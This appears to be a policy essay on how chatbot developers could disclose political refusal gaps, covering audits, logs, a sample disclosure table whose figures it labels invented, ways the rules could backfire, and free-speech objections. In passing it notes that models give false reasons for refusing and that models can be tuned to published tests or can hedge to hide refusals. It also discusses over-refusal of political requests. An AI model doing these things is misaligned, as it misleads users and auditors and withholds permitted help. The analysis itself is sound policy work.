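**Refusal rates by side.** Publishing refusal rates for each political side is the only disclosure that shows the gap directly, and it takes little extra work for a company that already runs paired prompts. Deciding what the sides are is harder. Two may be enough for the United States, but a country with seven parties has 21 possible pairs. Sending the same request for every party and publishing all seven rates would be simpler. Somebody independent should choose the parties and topics, since a developer could otherwise leave out the ones its model handles badly.

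**Notices to users.** A notice could lead more people to look for the answer elsewhere, so it might reduce the political effect as well as reveal the refusal, much as warnings weakened the effect of biased search results.

The chatbot shouldn't write the notice, because models often give false reasons for refusing. If a filter or a product-level block stopped the request, the software can record and display the rule that applied. But most refusals that a model learned in training aren't based on a specific rule. In those cases, an honest notice would state only that the model declined and that the company has no policy against the request. Even that would let users know it was worth asking again. A precise explanation of why a chatbot refused to help with a weapon could help someone get around the refusal, so developers could limit detailed notices to political requests.

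**Logs of policy changes.** When AI Watchman recorded a jump in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September 2025, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had changed a rule. A dated public log would have helped them find out. Logs are most useful for product-level blocks, where a short list can show the whole problem. If Amazon had published Alexa's overrides in August 2024, any reader could have seen that they included Trump and Biden but not Harris.

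A log of rules can't show a change that nobody planned, such as a new model that happens to refuse more. Developers should therefore rerun a fixed set of paired prompts before every major update and record both results. They may object that frequent entries would reveal business secrets, but a log doesn't have to include training methods or the full text of a filter.

**Reports of government demands.** Google, Meta and X already publish reports on government requests to remove content, and chatbot companies could use the same format. Their reports would need to separate formal orders from informal requests and state what the company changed in response. They would be most valuable in countries like China, where the government reviews models before release. However, a government that censors chatbots can also forbid companies to discuss the censorship, and informal pressure may leave no record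 to report.

The US guidance includes a question agencies can ask vendors about changes made to satisfy foreign governments, but no matching question about changes made to please the US government.

**Access for outside auditors.** An auditor can check a developer's figures and test things the developer never thought of or preferred not to publish. This requires accounts with and without memory, older versions of the model for comparison, and permission to run automated tests on the consumer app. Anyone can buy API access, but repeated tests get expensive, and *LLM Civic Discourse* suggests that universities share the cost of large studies. Developers could give auditors free credits, provided the developers can't withdraw the credits after a bad result.

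If developers published how often people ask chatbots political questions and how the chatbots respond, researchers could estimate much more accurately how many people refusals reach. But conversations can reveal people's political opinions, so developers should release only counts, with random noise added to hide whether any one person is included.

The noise has little effect on large counts. Differential privacy, a common method, adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 at a fairly strong setting (ε = 0.1), provided each person is counted at most once. If a chatbot refused 1,480 of 40,000 right-leaning requests, an error of 14 would change the 3.7% rate by less than 0.04 percentage points. For a local ballot measure with 7 refusals in 200 requests, the same error would make the figure useless. A refusal gap could matter most on local issues, so researchers would still need to test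 those themselves.

Usage data can't replace paired prompts, because real requests aren't matched across political sides. If one side's users ask for insulting posts more often, the chatbot will refuse a larger share of their requests even when it treats the sides equally.

### A sample disclosure

This table shows what a developer could publish for each major model. All the figures are invented. The API results use the earlier example of a chatbot with a refusal gap of 1.4 points.

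| | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Test date | March 2–6 | March 2–6 |
| Setup | No system prompt | Free version, memory off |
| Published test set | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics | Same |
| Runs per prompt | 5, each in a new conversation | Same |
| Left-leaning prompts refused | 31 (2.3%) | 62 (4.6%) |
| Right-leaning prompts refused | 50 (3.7%) | 95 (7.0%) |
| Refusal gap (95% interval) | 1.4 points (0.5 to 2.3) | 2.4 points (1.3 to 3.6) |
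| Pairs with both prompts refused | 20 | 48 |
| Pairs with only the left-leaning prompt refused | 11 | 14 |
| Pairs with only the right-leaning prompt refused | 30 | 47 |
| Hedged answers, left / right | 8.0% / 10.0% | 9.0% / 11.0% |
| Gap on 450 unpublished pairs (95% interval) | 3.1 points (1.0 to 5.2) | 3.8 points (1.5 to 6.1) |
| Share of real refusals the grader caught, left / right | 95% / 93% | 94% / 93% |
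| Product-level blocks on political requests | None | One, with the list of terms attached |

A prompt counts as refused here if the chatbot refused it in at least three of the five runs. The developer would also publish every response with its label, so readers could apply a different definition.

In this example, the app refuses about twice as many prompts as the API does, and its gap is a point wider. The product-level block is the likely cause, and outsiders could use the attached list of terms to check. If the developer had published only the API column, outsiders wouldn't have known there was a difference to investigate.

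An outside auditor supplied the unpublished prompts. The gap is larger on these prompts, but the difference of 1.7 points between the two API results could easily be due to chance with only 450 pairs. At the same rates, the auditor would need about 1,000 pairs to be reasonably confident that the difference is real. If it is, the developer might have tuned the model to the published test.

A rule could require a minimum precision instead of a fixed number of prompts. If a chatbot refuses only one of the two prompts in about 3% of pairs, as the API version does here, about 1,150 pairs are enough to measure the gap to within 1 percentage point. Measuring it to within half a point takes about 4,600.

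### How disclosure rules can backfire

Developers will try to score well on any number they have to publish, for example by training on the public prompts. The unpublished prompts in the sample table guard against this. If auditors release those prompts after each test so that the developer can check the results, the auditors will have to write new ones for the next test.

Turning refusals into hedged answers is harder to prevent and could do more damage. Suppose that 30% of refused users never find the answer elsewhere, compared with 90% of those who get a hedged answer, and that for each of these users a hedged answer harms the requested side half as much as a refusal. Replacing refusals with hedged answers would then raise the average loss per request from 0.3 missed answers to the equivalent of 0.45. The published refusal gap would fall to zero while the political effect grew by half.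 These inputs are guesses, but the example shows why a rule should cover hedged answers from the start.

A developer can also close the gap by refusing more prompts. In the sample table, the API version would reach a gap of zero if it refused 19 more left-leaning prompts, but this would not help users. Refusing all political prompts would also eliminate the gap. Publishing only the gap would reward developers for these extra refusals, which readers could see if both sides' refusal rates were published.

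Another danger is that developers will treat true and false claims alike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned StateScoop that a demand for neutrality could lead a chatbot to give the claim that the Moon landing was staged the same weight as the evidence that it happened. A refusal test can create this pressure if it pairs a request for an accurate essay with a request for a false one and counts any difference as bias. Testers can reduce the pressure by reporting such pairs separately, though people will disagree about which pairs to separate. Requiring a gap of zero would turn each of these disagreements into a dispute over compliance, so it seems better to require publication without setting a maximum gap.

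Governments can also use neutrality rules to push their own views. Idaho's bill requires models to be neutral but also lists disfavoured concepts, including "systemic racism", "social justice" and "gender theory". H.R. 5315 names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models shouldn't favour. A developer that wanted to keep a government contract might make its model more likely to refuse to argue for such ideas, which could create a refusal gap against the left. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns of government overreach and argues that officials couldn't easily enforce a neutrality policy.

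The risk isn't limited to one party or country. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes concerns that Thierry Breton, then an EU commissioner, was encouraging platforms to suppress politically objectionable content. Officials have less room to apply such pressure when a rule requires companies to publish figures but doesn't let officials decide which results are acceptable. They could still single out a company over its figures, but its critics and competitors would have the same figures to argue with.

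### Free-speech objections

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues that rules on expressive AI systems raise serious First Amendment concerns when they compel disclosures or interfere with editorial judgement. Deciding what a chatbot will write resembles deciding what a newspaper will print, and few people would want the government to make newspapers report how many letters they rejected from each party. FIRE also warns that vague rules encourage developers to suppress lawful outputs to stay out of legal trouble. A company that had to defend its treatment of every political topic might make its chatbot avoid politics.

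One reply is that a refusal rate is a fact about a product, which the developer can publish while denying that it shows bias and without changing the model. US courts are more lenient about compelled commercial disclosures when the information is purely factual and uncontroversial. But a refusal rate by political side might not qualify, because people disagree about what counts as a refusal and which requests belong to which side. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. A law requiring developers to report political refusals could raise similar First Amendment concerns.

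Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring less interpretation from developers. A developer could publish the responses and its own definition of refusal, and leave others to sort the responses by political side. Requiring access for auditors raises even fewer speech concerns, because the auditor reports the findings. The government can also require more as a customer than as a regulator, which is how the federal guidance works, although there are limits on the conditions it can attach to a contract.

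The newspaper comparison also has limits. Readers can see everything a newspaper prints and judge its politics, but chatbot users see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether someone with different politics would have received an answer. This is probably the best argument for treating chatbots differently, but it is a stronger reason to let people test chatbots than to make companies describe their own products.

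### Whether voluntary publication is enough

Developers have already published a good deal without a law requiring it. In July 2025, OpenAI pointed to its public rules for model behaviour and promised new tests for political bias based on everyday use (*Intellectual freedom by design*, 2025). It published the results in October, and Anthropic released its test prompts and grading instructions a month later. Companies have commercial reasons to continue because customers in both parties dislike biased products and federal buyers can ask for the results.

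A law could also do harm by locking in a poor measure. If Congress had required developers to report refusal rates in 2023, the standard test might ignore hedged answers, and developers would now be designing their models to pass it. Voluntary methods are easier to improve. If current gaps are as small as they seem, their effect on national opinion is unlikely to justify an expensive reporting system.

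But none of the voluntary figures described so far gives a separate refusal rate for each political side, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both run tests that could produce one. The companies use different prompts and definitions, so their results aren't comparable, and any company can stop publishing after a bad year. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites an index that shows meaningful declines in developers' transparency.

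A reasonable compromise would be to require only the information that outsiders can't get themselves. Outsiders can already fill in most of the API column of the sample table. Only the developer can list its product-level blocks, count real refusals by topic, or let auditors test the consumer app without breaking its terms of use. These requirements would be easy to meet, and they wouldn't require a company to say anything about its own politics.
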